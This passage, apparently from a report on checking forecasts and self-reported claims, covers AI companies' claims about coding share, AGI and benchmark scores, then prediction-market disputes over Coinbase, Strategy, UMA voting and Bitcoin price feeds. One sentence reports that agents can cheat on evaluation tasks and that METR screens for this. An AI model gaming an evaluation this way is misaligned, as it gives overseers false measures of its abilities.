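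Despite this uncertainty, METR's measure lets people score a forecast without relying on the company that built the model. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought the forecast was much too conservative. The longest horizon measured in November was 27 hours, close to the original forecast. The comparison isn't perfect, because METR had added harder tasks in the meantime and Cotra had joined METR. But METR doesn't sell the models it was measuring, and it had published its method before Cotra made the forecast.

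### Ninety per cent of whose code?

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. He didn't specify whether "the code" meant Anthropic's code or everyone's, or whether it included scripts that programmers run once and throw away.

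Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* traced Amodei's later statements about the prediction and how the press reported them. In September 2025, at the end of the six months, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles mostly repeated the stronger claim.

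Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged that the prediction had probably failed. It estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into a shared codebase, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. Redwood also interpreted the forecast generously, taking "the code" to mean Anthropic's own. The forecast was much further off for professional programming as a whole.

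Both sides could be describing the same company. If three of ten equally productive teams use AI for 90% of their code and the other seven use it for 33%, the company average is about 50%. Counting temporary scripts can change the figure just as much. If engineers merge 100,000 lines, half of them written by AI, and AI also writes 400,000 lines of scripts that nobody keeps, then AI has written 90% of all the code. Redwood thought a count that included every useful script would come closer to 90% than to 50%.

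Later figures varied too. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, but a spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Nolan also cited a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

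Anthropic gave a more formal figure in the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In an amended version, the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写*, 2026).

| Date | Code | Share written by AI | Who gave the figure |
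|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic's code | 70%, 80% or 90% | Amodei |
| October 2025 | Many teams at Anthropic | 90% | Amodei |
| October 2025 | Merged code across Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's code | "Pretty much 100%" | Cherny |
| January 2026 | Anthropic's code | 70% to 90% | Anthropic spokesperson |
| January 2026 (publication) | US Python functions on GitHub | About 29% | Study in *Science* |
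| September 2026 | Contributions to Anthropic's codebase | Over 90% | Anthropic's filing |

The forecast was therefore wrong about its deadline on the most natural reading, but roughly right about where Anthropic was heading. The company had passed 90% by September 2026, about 18 months after the forecast, and may have done so earlier. Redwood had guessed nine to 15 months.

A forecaster's score would have depended heavily on who judged the outcome. Redwood interpreted Amodei's words as roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.42 under Redwood's verdict, but would have scored 0.12 if the platform had accepted "absolutely true" as the settlement.

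#### Formal statements and casual remarks

Redwood concluded that readers shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's casual remarks on such questions, especially when he had a reason to make AI progress look fast. It was willing to believe precise claims in Anthropic's *system cards*, the technical reports published with new models, because more safeguards prevent false claims from being published in them. It urged the company to use system cards to report the share of code and explain how it had measured that share.

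The economics of self-reports support this view, because several people usually check a formal document and a precise number is easier to prove false than "on many teams". Investors can also sue over materially false claims in a registration statement. But the filing also gave Anthropic a motive to impress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, so a high share of AI-written code would help persuade investors that the plan was working.

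Formal figures can also be hard to interpret. According to the amended filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the 2024 average. If AI wrote exactly 90% of that code, the remaining 10% would be more than 4.5 times the 2024 average. It seems unlikely that engineers were writing that much more by hand. If they wrote no more than before, AI's share must have been about 98%, which is consistent with "over 90%". The two figures may also count code differently.

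Neither figure measures how much faster Anthropic's engineers work. Redwood guessed in 2025 that even at 90% the productivity gain would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Models have improved greatly since then, but it is still hard to tell from lines of code how much useful work was done.

News reports can also change the meaning of a precise figure. A 2026 headline on the French trade site LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, referred to Claude's own code, but the filing covered contributions to Anthropic's codebase.

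Redwood worried that its criticism might discourage executives from making specific forecasts. Amodei's forecast, unlike a claim that something is "plausible", was precise enough for someone to argue that it had failed.

### The contract that depended on artificial general intelligence

A disputed forecast about code mostly affects a company's reputation, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once tied a great deal of money to an even vaguer question: whether OpenAI had achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when that happened.

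*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording over time. In 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition included no list of jobs, performance test or outside judge, and OpenAI would decide for itself when it had achieved AGI.

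In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars.

The profit test still depended on a prediction, because it measured the ability to generate profits rather than profits already earned. If OpenAI had earned 10 billion dollars from a system, somebody would still have had to predict whether it could earn the other 90 billion. The test also had little to do with the charter's definition. A company might earn 100 billion dollars from a popular entertainment product, or build a system that outperforms most workers and find that competition keeps profits low.

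#### An expert panel

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced the change without naming the panel's members or explaining who would choose them or what definition of AGI they would use.

OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist.

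The panel would check only a claim that OpenAI had built AGI. This made sense for the payments, because OpenAI could gain from falsely claiming AGI but not from falsely denying it. It would have been less useful to the public, because the panel would have had nothing to review if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid regulation.

The 2025 agreement also made the verdict less important. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI, and its rights to research methods would expire by 2030 even if the panel never met.

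In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later, they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's rights through 2032 would no longer be exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

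Nobody had tested the definition of AGI or the panel. The companies solved the problem by making the payments depend on dates and revenue instead. The revenue figures still come from OpenAI's accounts, but accountants have far more practice at checking revenue than anyone has at checking for AGI.

Microsoft could bargain for better terms because it held roughly 27% of OpenAI's business and stood to lose money from a bad verdict. People who follow OpenAI's public forecasts have no comparable power, and nobody had a contractual right to request an independent assessment when the company announced that it had its research intern.

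### Company benchmark scores and outside reruns

Benchmark scores are much easier to check than some other claims about AI models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, and outsiders can rerun the test once customers can use the model.

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. When the research group Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. The difference is too large to be chance, which typically moves a 10% score on a 300-question test by only about two percentage points. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the one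 OpenAI had tested in December.

Also in April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, which initially ranked second. The version Meta released ranked 32nd.

Neither case required a false score. Testing conditions alone can produce a large gap. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each problem on one attempt, and a company gives it four attempts and counts any success, its expected score is

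$$1-0.75^4\approx 68\%.$$

An outsider who allows the model one attempt will get about 25%. Both numbers are correct, so a forecast that the model will "score above 50%" could settle either way.

Company scores and outside reruns should agree closely when both sides use the same model version, questions, tools, number of attempts, computing budget and grading method. Agreement is most likely on questions with a single checkable answer. It is less likely when another AI model grades essays, or when agents can cheat and testers disagree about whether to count the result. METR's reviewers check for cheating both manually and automatically before they publish a time horizon.

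A matching rerun confirms a model's score, but it doesn't show that the model can do the job people associate with that score. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models in the title, which led its index of benchmark results. A forecast based on accurate company scores could therefore still be wrong about how the models would perform in an office.

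Outsiders sometimes reach a figure at least as impressive as the company's. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its progress by at least 1.5 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (recounted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase, but not all, to AI's help with research. The two estimates are compatible because Anthropic gave only a minimum.

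METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small randomised trial, provides a check that doesn't depend on company data. It assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 while they tried to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The trial compares two AI models on one task, so it doesn't measure how much AI speeds up a whole company.

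Anthropic could have reasons to bias its own estimate in either direction. A high number might attract investors, but it might also suggest that the company had crossed its safety framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. A reader who assumes that AI companies always exaggerate their progress could therefore underestimate that progress.

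## Prediction market disputes in which the subject decided or disclosed the outcome

People can lose money in a prediction market dispute, whereas a company's critics lose at most an argument when it grades its own forecast. The market disputes also leave a detailed record of rules, prices and votes.

### Reading out the winning words

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by saying "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket had bet about 84,000 dollars on which words would come up during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Armstrong wrote on X that he did this spontaneously after a colleague posted a link to the markets in a chat.

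The bets settled correctly because Armstrong did say the words, but this was an almost pure case of outcome manipulation. In economic models of such manipulation, changing an outcome takes effort, which people weigh against what they stand to win. Armstrong needed only a few seconds and didn't have to hold a bet. A trader who had studied every earlier Coinbase call might have had good reason to give "Web3" a 30% chance, but that work became useless once Armstrong had seen the list.

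A subject can also bet on its own behaviour. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, recount that in February 2026 George Santos, a former member of Congress, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address, and tried to move the price by posting misleading messages about his plans. In July the CFTC made him give up $17,569.98, pay a $17,500 penalty and stop trading for three years.

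A penalty about as large as the profit deters only people who think they have at least a 50% chance of being caught, though the trading ban is a further deterrent. Santos was fairly easy to catch because he was a public figure trading on a regulated exchange. An aide or a friend who placed the same bet would have been harder to find.

### Strategy sells 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly called MicroStrategy, is a listed company with a huge bitcoin reserve. Its chairman, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell any of it. Polymarket offered contracts on whether the company would sell bitcoin by various dates, including 31 May 2026.

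Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by May 31, 2026?* reproduces the settlement rules. The answer was "yes" if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on that date, and "no" otherwise. The main settlement source was "information from MSTR and on-chain data" (MSTR is Strategy's stock ticker), and a consensus of credible reporting was a further source. On-chain data, the public record of bitcoin transfers, shows coins moving between addresses but not whether the owner sold them, so in practice traders depended on the company to say whether it had sold.

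The digital-asset firm Galaxy (2026) traced what happened next.

| Date (2026) | Event | Price of a "yes" share |
|---|---|---|
| 26 to 31 May | Strategy sells 32 bitcoin for about 2.5 million dollars | About 10 cents before the news |
| 1 June | Strategy discloses the sale in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Rises to about 80 cents |
| 1 June, 1 p.m. | Polymarket adds a note to the contract | Falls below 1 cent within seconds |
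| By 3 June | Traders challenge two proposals to settle "no" | About 0.3 cents |
| 3 June | A final vote settles the contract "no" | Worthless |

Polymarket said in a note that nobody had confirmed a sale within the contract's timeframe, and that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." One trader had just spent about $532,000 on roughly 700,000 "yes" shares at around 76 cents each, which seemed like a sure profit once the filing was public. The shares were now worth less than $7,000.

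Strategy sold only 0.0038% of its bitcoin, but reports of the amount bet on the sale vary widely. The Defiant (2026) reported more than 60 million dollars in trading volume while the contract was waiting for the final vote. Blockport's *Polymarket $150M Bitcoin-sale dispute goes to UMA token vote* described a market of roughly 150 million dollars, and Galaxy reported a volume of 301 million on 3 June.

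Volume counts every trade, so a share that changes hands five times is counted five times. Trading continued during the dispute, which may explain much of the difference. Volume can also mean the money traders paid or the face value of the shares they bought. Someone who buys a million shares at half a cent each pays $5,000 for shares with a face value of $1 million. None of the three figures measures how much the losing side lost.

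#### Event date or disclosure date?

The best argument for "yes" is the wording of the rules, which required Strategy to sell by the deadline but didn't require the sale to be known by then. The rules named the company's own information as a primary source, and the company's filing dated the sale to May. Other contracts routinely settle on evidence that appears after the period they cover. Kalshi's contract on Tesla's deliveries, for example, pays according to a figure that Tesla publishes after the quarter ends. Galaxy, which held "yes" shares, called Polymarket's note a retroactive rule change.

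The best argument for "no" is that a market has to close. If later proof always counts, it is never safe to pay the people who bet on "no", because Strategy might reveal in July that it had sold in May. The rules set no waiting period and, as Coin Insider pointed out, did not say clearly whether proof had to exist by the deadline. If it did, the judge would consider only what was publicly known at 11:59 p.m. on 31 May, and no sale was publicly known by then.

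The argument for using the event date seems stronger here. The evidence arrived the next day, before the contract had settled, so there was no risk of waiting endlessly for it. Polymarket also published its stricter reading only after traders had bet large sums on the filing. Still, some of those traders share the blame. Anyone who paid 76 cents for a share after reading that the sale had happened was betting on how the judges would read the rules, and no longer on what Strategy would do.

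Polymarket's other contracts in the series settled on the same filing without a dispute.

| Deadline | Sale by the deadline | Disclosure by the deadline | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Yes | No | No |
| 30 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 31 December | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A disclosure-date rule gives Strategy more power over the result than an event-date rule does. Under either rule, Strategy controls whether it sells, but under a disclosure-date rule it can also determine the result after a sale by filing before or after the deadline. The deadline fell on a Sunday and the company filed on Monday. Nothing suggests that Strategy timed its filing with the bet in mind, but an employee who held "no" shares and had some influence over the filing could have profited from a delay of a few hours.

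Settling a contract by disclosure date also changes what a forecaster's record measures. Someone who gave a sale by 31 May a 10% chance was badly wrong about Strategy's behaviour, but has a Brier score of 0.01 because the contract settled "no". If the contract had settled by the date of the sale, the score would have been 0.81.

William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held "yes" shares, sued Polymarket and its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, in a New York state court on 3 July. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). In their complaint, they treat Strategy's filing as the contract's designated source, according to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026).

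#### When the subject's word is false

Everyone in the Strategy dispute accepted that the company's filing was true, but Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) describes an earlier contract in which the evidence was wrong. Traders bet on whether the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, would cut 3 billion dollars of diversity contracts before March. Under the rules, the judges had to use the total on doge-tracker.com. The site showed more than 3 billion dollars, but according to Protos that total was based on false claims by DOGE.

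The website looked like an outside source, but its figures came from the subject. If a figure were false, a judge could reject it only by overriding the rules that traders had relied on. Strategy's case was easier in one respect, because a company that lies in an SEC filing risks legal penalties.

### How UMA decides a dispute

Token holders, not Polymarket, formally made the final decision in the Strategy case. Polymarket's international platform sends disputes to UMA (Universal Market Access), an oracle that relies on votes by owners of a cryptocurrency token of the same name. *Strange Judges* (ReadOn, 2026) traces this arrangement partly to Polymarket's 2022 settlement with the CFTC over alleged violations of US trading rules. Handing disputes to a scattered group of token holders strengthened Polymarket's claim to be an offshore platform beyond the reach of American regulators.

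The process starts when somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, which was about $750 in the Strategy case. UMA calls its oracle "optimistic" because it treats the proposal as correct, and the contract pays out accordingly, unless someone challenges it. A challenger must post a bond of the same size. After the first challenge, somebody makes a new proposal. If that is also challenged, the question goes to a vote.

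Voting lasts 48 to 96 hours. Each token carries one vote, so people with more tokens have more say. Voters argue on the chat service Discord while trading on the contract continues. Voters in the minority lose some of their staked tokens to the majority.

Polymarket still used this process in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reported that traders had twice challenged a "yes" on whether bitcoin had moved from wallets belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. The rules rely on Arkham, a private company, to identify which wallets are Nakamoto's.

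#### Voting with the expected majority

UMA's penalty is meant to punish wrong answers. But UMA has no separate record of the right answer, so it punishes unpopular ones.

Let $m$ be the probability that most votes will go to "no". Suppose a voter gains $g$ by siding with the majority and loses $c$ by siding with the minority. Compared with voting "yes", voting "no" changes the voter's expected reward by

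$$(2m-1)(g+c).$$

Voting "no" has the higher expected payoff whenever "no" is more likely to win, even if the true answer is "yes". Suppose a voter gains 5 dollars for matching the winning outcome and loses 50 dollars otherwise. If "no" has an 80% chance of winning, voting "no" is worth 33 dollars more on average than voting "yes". A voter who is certain that Strategy sold bitcoin in May still does better by voting that it didn't.

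The system can work despite this. Strangers who want to vote alike need something to agree on, and the truth is often the obvious choice. Voting honestly is profitable if voters expect each other to do the same. Problems arise when they expect each other to follow some other signal, such as a note from the platform or an announcement by a very large voter.

Both signals appeared in a contract on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Devor (2026) investigated the contract for Barron's in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*. In March, reporters asked Trump whether the two had spoken about the war in Iran, and he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed one. On 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" on Discord. The price of "yes"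 climbed to 96.5 cents without any fresh news about a call.

Polymarket then stated that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had talked. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the contract settled "no". Polymarket had good reason not to rely on one participant's word about a private conversation. But between the two votes, the voters learned only Polymarket's opinion, from which they could guess how others would react, and nothing new about the conversation.

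In the Strategy case, about 98.6% of the voting power backed "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). That margin is weak evidence of whether voters thought the company had sold bitcoin in May. Before the vote ended, one trader, who claimed to have lost 500,000 dollars, argued that UMA had to apply Polymarket's rules as written, and that Polymarket had now written the outcome into them. Officially, a Polymarket note is only guidance that voters "should" consider, but Galaxy says that voters treat these notes as binding and have never overturned one.

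#### The Ukraine minerals contract

At least one earlier dispute seems to contradict Galaxy. In March 2025, Polymarket traders bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The contract settled "yes" late that month, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its own clarification but refused refunds, saying this was not a market failure.

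Suspicion fell on a large UMA holder who had reportedly cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the vote. Since that is less than a majority, others must have voted "yes" too. Some may have believed "yes" was correct, because officials had reported in February that the two sides had agreed on terms. Others may have followed the large holder to avoid the penalty.

Ukraine and the United States had much less to do with this dispute than Strategy had with its own. Anyone could see from public statements that they had not signed anything, and nobody was waiting for a company filing. Better disclosure by either government would have changed little, because the disagreement was over how the judges had read the evidence and why.

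### Voters who bet on the disputes they decide

UMA does not stop voters from betting on the questions they settle. In an analysis of a year of voting records, published in May 2026, The Wall Street Journal found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts and that at least one voter had bet on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, according to ReadOn. Galaxy puts this at roughly one dispute in five. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes.

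Barron's randomly sampled 50 questions that UMA voters had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet on the outcome, and all of these voters voted in line with their bets.

The two newspapers' figures for the share of disputes with a conflicted voter, about 20% and 72%, are too far apart to be due to chance, even with a sample of only 50. Barron's looked at a shorter and more recent period, and the newspapers may have used different methods to match voters to traders. Both figures could be too low, because a voter can keep tokens in one wallet and bet from another.

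The perfect match between votes and bets does not prove corruption, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "yes" has a reason to buy "yes" shares and then vote "yes". To tell honest votes from corrupt ones, a researcher would need cases where the bet conflicted with what the voter had believed beforehand, but blockchain records don't show what voters believed.

A former member of the committee UMA.rocks, known as Scout, has defended letting people vote on disputes in which they have a bet. The committee votes on behalf of other token holders and has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. It dismissed Scout after allegations of manipulation, which Scout denied. Scout told the Journal that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research, while those with a bet have a reason to find the right answer. A bet does give voters a reason to work harder, but it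 also gives them a reason to look only for evidence that supports their side.

Polymarket told Barron's that voters who give wrong answers lose tokens, and that this deters them whatever they have bet elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the size of the bet. Suppose a voter has 100,000 tokens, worth $51,000 at the May 2026 price of 51 cents, and would lose 1% of them, or $510, for voting with the minority. If the voter also holds 50,000 "no" shares, a dishonest "no" vote is profitable on average if it raises the chance of a "no" outcome by slightly more than one percentage point. One of the ten largest wallets might be able to raise it that much, though a small voter can't.

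UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the votes with potential conflicts had been too small to change any result. This is a stronger defence than one based on what the penalties should achieve, because it concerns what happened. But it would not rule out indirect influence. In the Trump and Xi case, the announcement of one large vote moved the price sharply. If voters with conflicts persuade others to join them, they can help cause a result that would stand even without their own votes.

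All UMA tokens together were worth about 46 million dollars in May. In the Strategy contract, the ten largest holders on each side held about 120 million shares, each of which would pay one dollar if it won. The money at stake in a single dispute could therefore exceed the value of all the tokens used to vote on it. An attack would cost more than these figures suggest, because buying enough tokens to control a vote would drive up their price, and an obvious theft might then make them worthless, though people who already own many tokens would not need to buy them.

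Polymarket also pointed out that only 0.21% of its markets went to a UMA vote in the previous 12 months. That is reassuring about routine questions, but the rate may be low largely because so many of the markets are automatic contracts. Polymarket opens 288 five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin each day, and few people have reason to dispute any one of them. The monthly number of UMA votes on Polymarket questions also more than tripled in a year, reaching 354 in March 2026.

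Kalshi decides outcomes itself rather than by token vote, so it has no anonymous judges who may have bet on the result. Disputes still occur, and Macey and Enriques describe the settlement of its contract on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's supreme leader as "extremely problematic". Traders also need to trust that an exchange that settles its own contracts did not favour one side, much as they need to trust Polymarket when it adds a note.

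### Price feeds can be moved too

Galaxy proposes removing voters from any question with a clear factual answer, such as one about a filing or a price. Using code to read a number avoids the problem of voters who have bet on the outcome or follow the crowd, but someone may be able to change the number.

Dai and colleagues found manipulation of five-minute Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket, even though the settlement system was designed to prevent it. Until August 2026, Polymarket settled these contracts on a single reading from Chainlink, an oracle that combines prices from many exchanges so that no single exchange supplies the result. Several data firms each calculate an average price weighted by trade size. Independent computers each take the median of the firms' prices, and the network then takes the median of the computers' values.

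But prices on different exchanges tend to move together, because traders quickly buy Bitcoin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. The price on Binance, the largest exchange, was typically within 0.025% of the Chainlink price, or about $19 with Bitcoin at $77,000. A burst of buying on Binance could therefore push the combined price across the threshold that decided which bets won.

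Such a push makes sense only when it is cheap relative to the bet. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. Moving the larger market can still be cheap enough, because the manipulator has to move the price by only a few dollars, for a few seconds, in windows where the result is close or trading is thin. Of the windows that Dai and colleagues classed as manipulated, 56% fell overnight, compared with 40% of normal windows, and 44% fell at weekends, compared with 27%.

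Dai and colleagues also considered whether the late trades might come from firms that had sold these contracts and were buying Bitcoin to protect themselves against losses. But such a firm would usually build its position over the five minutes, and it would have almost nothing to protect once the result was nearly certain. The suspicious trades came in a burst at the end and sometimes overturned bets that had looked almost safe. The evidence of intent is indirect, though, because the researchers identified the suspected manipulators by their profits.

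In the manipulated windows, retail traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. The suspected manipulators, about one in 300 accounts that traded the contract, made money in these windows and only broke even in the others.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but its outcome was much harder to influence. Net order flow on Binance rose by only about 7% before it settled, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. Over fifteen minutes, the price has more time to move away from its starting level, so a small push at the end decides the result less often.

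Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, Bloomberg reported on it on 15 July, and Polymarket announced on 30 July that it would fix the problem by switching to an average price. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each account's profits without asking the company for data. Bets of this kind are now spreading to other assets. Kalshi listed fifteen-minute contracts on gold and silver in August, and the US exchange Cboe began listing daily yes-or-no options on the S&P 500 in June. The Cboe options run for at least a day, which should make a last-second push on the price less useful.

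Averaging helps because no single person controls the price of Bitcoin for a whole minute. It would not have helped with Armstrong's list or the date of Strategy's filing, because a single person or company had complete control over each.

### Should exchanges list these contracts at all?

Law professors Macey and Enriques propose keeping many such contracts off exchanges. They define a "corruption-prone event contract" as one whose payoff depends on events that market participants can materially influence, either themselves or through people under their influence. A contract can meet this definition even if nobody has tried to manipulate it.

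Macey and Enriques want regulators to treat bets on a referee's next call or a chief executive's next sentence the way British law treated insurance on a stranger's life. In 1774 Britain made it illegal to insure the life of someone in whose survival the buyer had no genuine interest. A policy on a stranger's life is a bet that pays if the stranger dies, so it gives the holder a reason to want that death. The law refused to recognise such policies rather than relying only on punishing murderers.

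One proposal would create a presumption against listing contracts that depend on a person's own acts, on statements or decisions that one individual controls, or on settlement sources that a participant can compromise. An exchange could overcome the presumption with safeguards such as objective settlement rules, a ban on trading by people close to the event, limits on bet size, or independent verification. It could also do so by showing that the stakes are trivial or that people need the contract to protect against a loss. For example, an exchange could still list contracts on the Federal Reserve's interest rate because businesses use them to manage real risks.

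The main practical advantage of not offering bets that one person can decide is that nobody has to prove intent. Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong could have called it a joke when he ended an earnings call by listing words that people had bet he would say. US prosecutors charged two Major League Baseball pitchers in November 2025 with rigging individual pitches for gamblers, but a pitcher who throws a ball instead of a strike can call it a mistake. If no exchange offers bets on single pitches, nobody can profit from rigging one on an exchange.

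#### The case against

The rival approach is to allow the contracts and punish manipulation afterwards. Macey and Enriques attribute a version of it to Turk and colleagues, who would treat outcome manipulation as an automatic violation and enforce the rule aggressively. This approach preserves honest traders' forecasts, and the Santos case shows that regulators can sometimes enforce such a rule. It works less well when the person who affects the outcome doesn't bet on it, as with Armstrong, who could have decided who won $84,000 without trading.

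A presumption against listing could also remove useful forecasts. Macey and Enriques argue that society loses little if nobody can bet on a referee's next call, which seems right. But investors have good reason to want forecasts of whether Strategy will sell bitcoin, whether a chief executive will resign, or whether a company will release a product on time. Such forecasts are valuable because a few people will decide the outcome and outsiders want to know what those people will do. Exchanges could ask for exceptions, but more than 8,000 new contracts appeared on US-regulated markets in May 2026 alone, and examining each one carefully would take a lot of staff.

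A ban also removes only the motive that the bet creates. Strategy's management had much larger reasons to sell bitcoin, or not to, than any winnings on Polymarket. The company raised the 2.5 million dollars to pay dividends on its preferred stock. Tesla cares far more about how investors react to its delivery figure than about a Kalshi contract. The proposal therefore makes most sense for acts that are trivial apart from the bet, such as saying "Web3" or wearing a certain colour. Macey and Enriques's exception for low stakes might still allow contracts on such acts. They accept that the harm in these cases falls mostly on people betting for amusement and on the market's reputation.

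#### Current US rules

American law already contains a general version of the proposal. An exchange registered with the CFTC may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that the exchange must also be able to prevent manipulation and distorted settlements, and must protect traders from abusive practices. But exchanges can usually list a new contract without the agency's explicit approval, so they are the first to judge whether their own contracts comply.

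The CFTC has tried to influence that judgement without a ban. In March 2026 it asked exchanges to talk to its staff before opening markets that might be vulnerable to manipulation (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). In September it warned exchanges about bets on a person's words or attendance, and told them to deal with the added risk of manipulation before listing such bets (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*).

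The CFTC's rule of 4 December 2026 sets out how the agency will decide whether contracts on war, gaming and the other listed activities are against the public interest. A 2024 proposal would have banned all such contracts automatically. Under the final rule, the agency first asks whether a contract "involves" a listed activity, which is true only if something that happens in that activity determines the settlement. It then judges the public interest case by case, according to Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

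In sport, this review can consider how easily one person could fix the result. According to Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*, when the CFTC proposed the rule in June, it treated a bet on the number of penalties a referee calls as more open to manipulation than a bet on who wins the Super Bowl. A bet on the words in an earnings call doesn't obviously involve any listed activity, so the main protection is still the general ban on contracts that are easy to manipulate.

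From 29 January 2027, exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). That should make it easier to discover whether an executive or an aide has bet on the executive's conduct. Polymarket now has a separate, regulated US platform that does not use UMA votes. But most Polymarket trading still takes place on the international platform, where the Strategy dispute occurred and traders can remain anonymous.

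## Independent verification of AI developers

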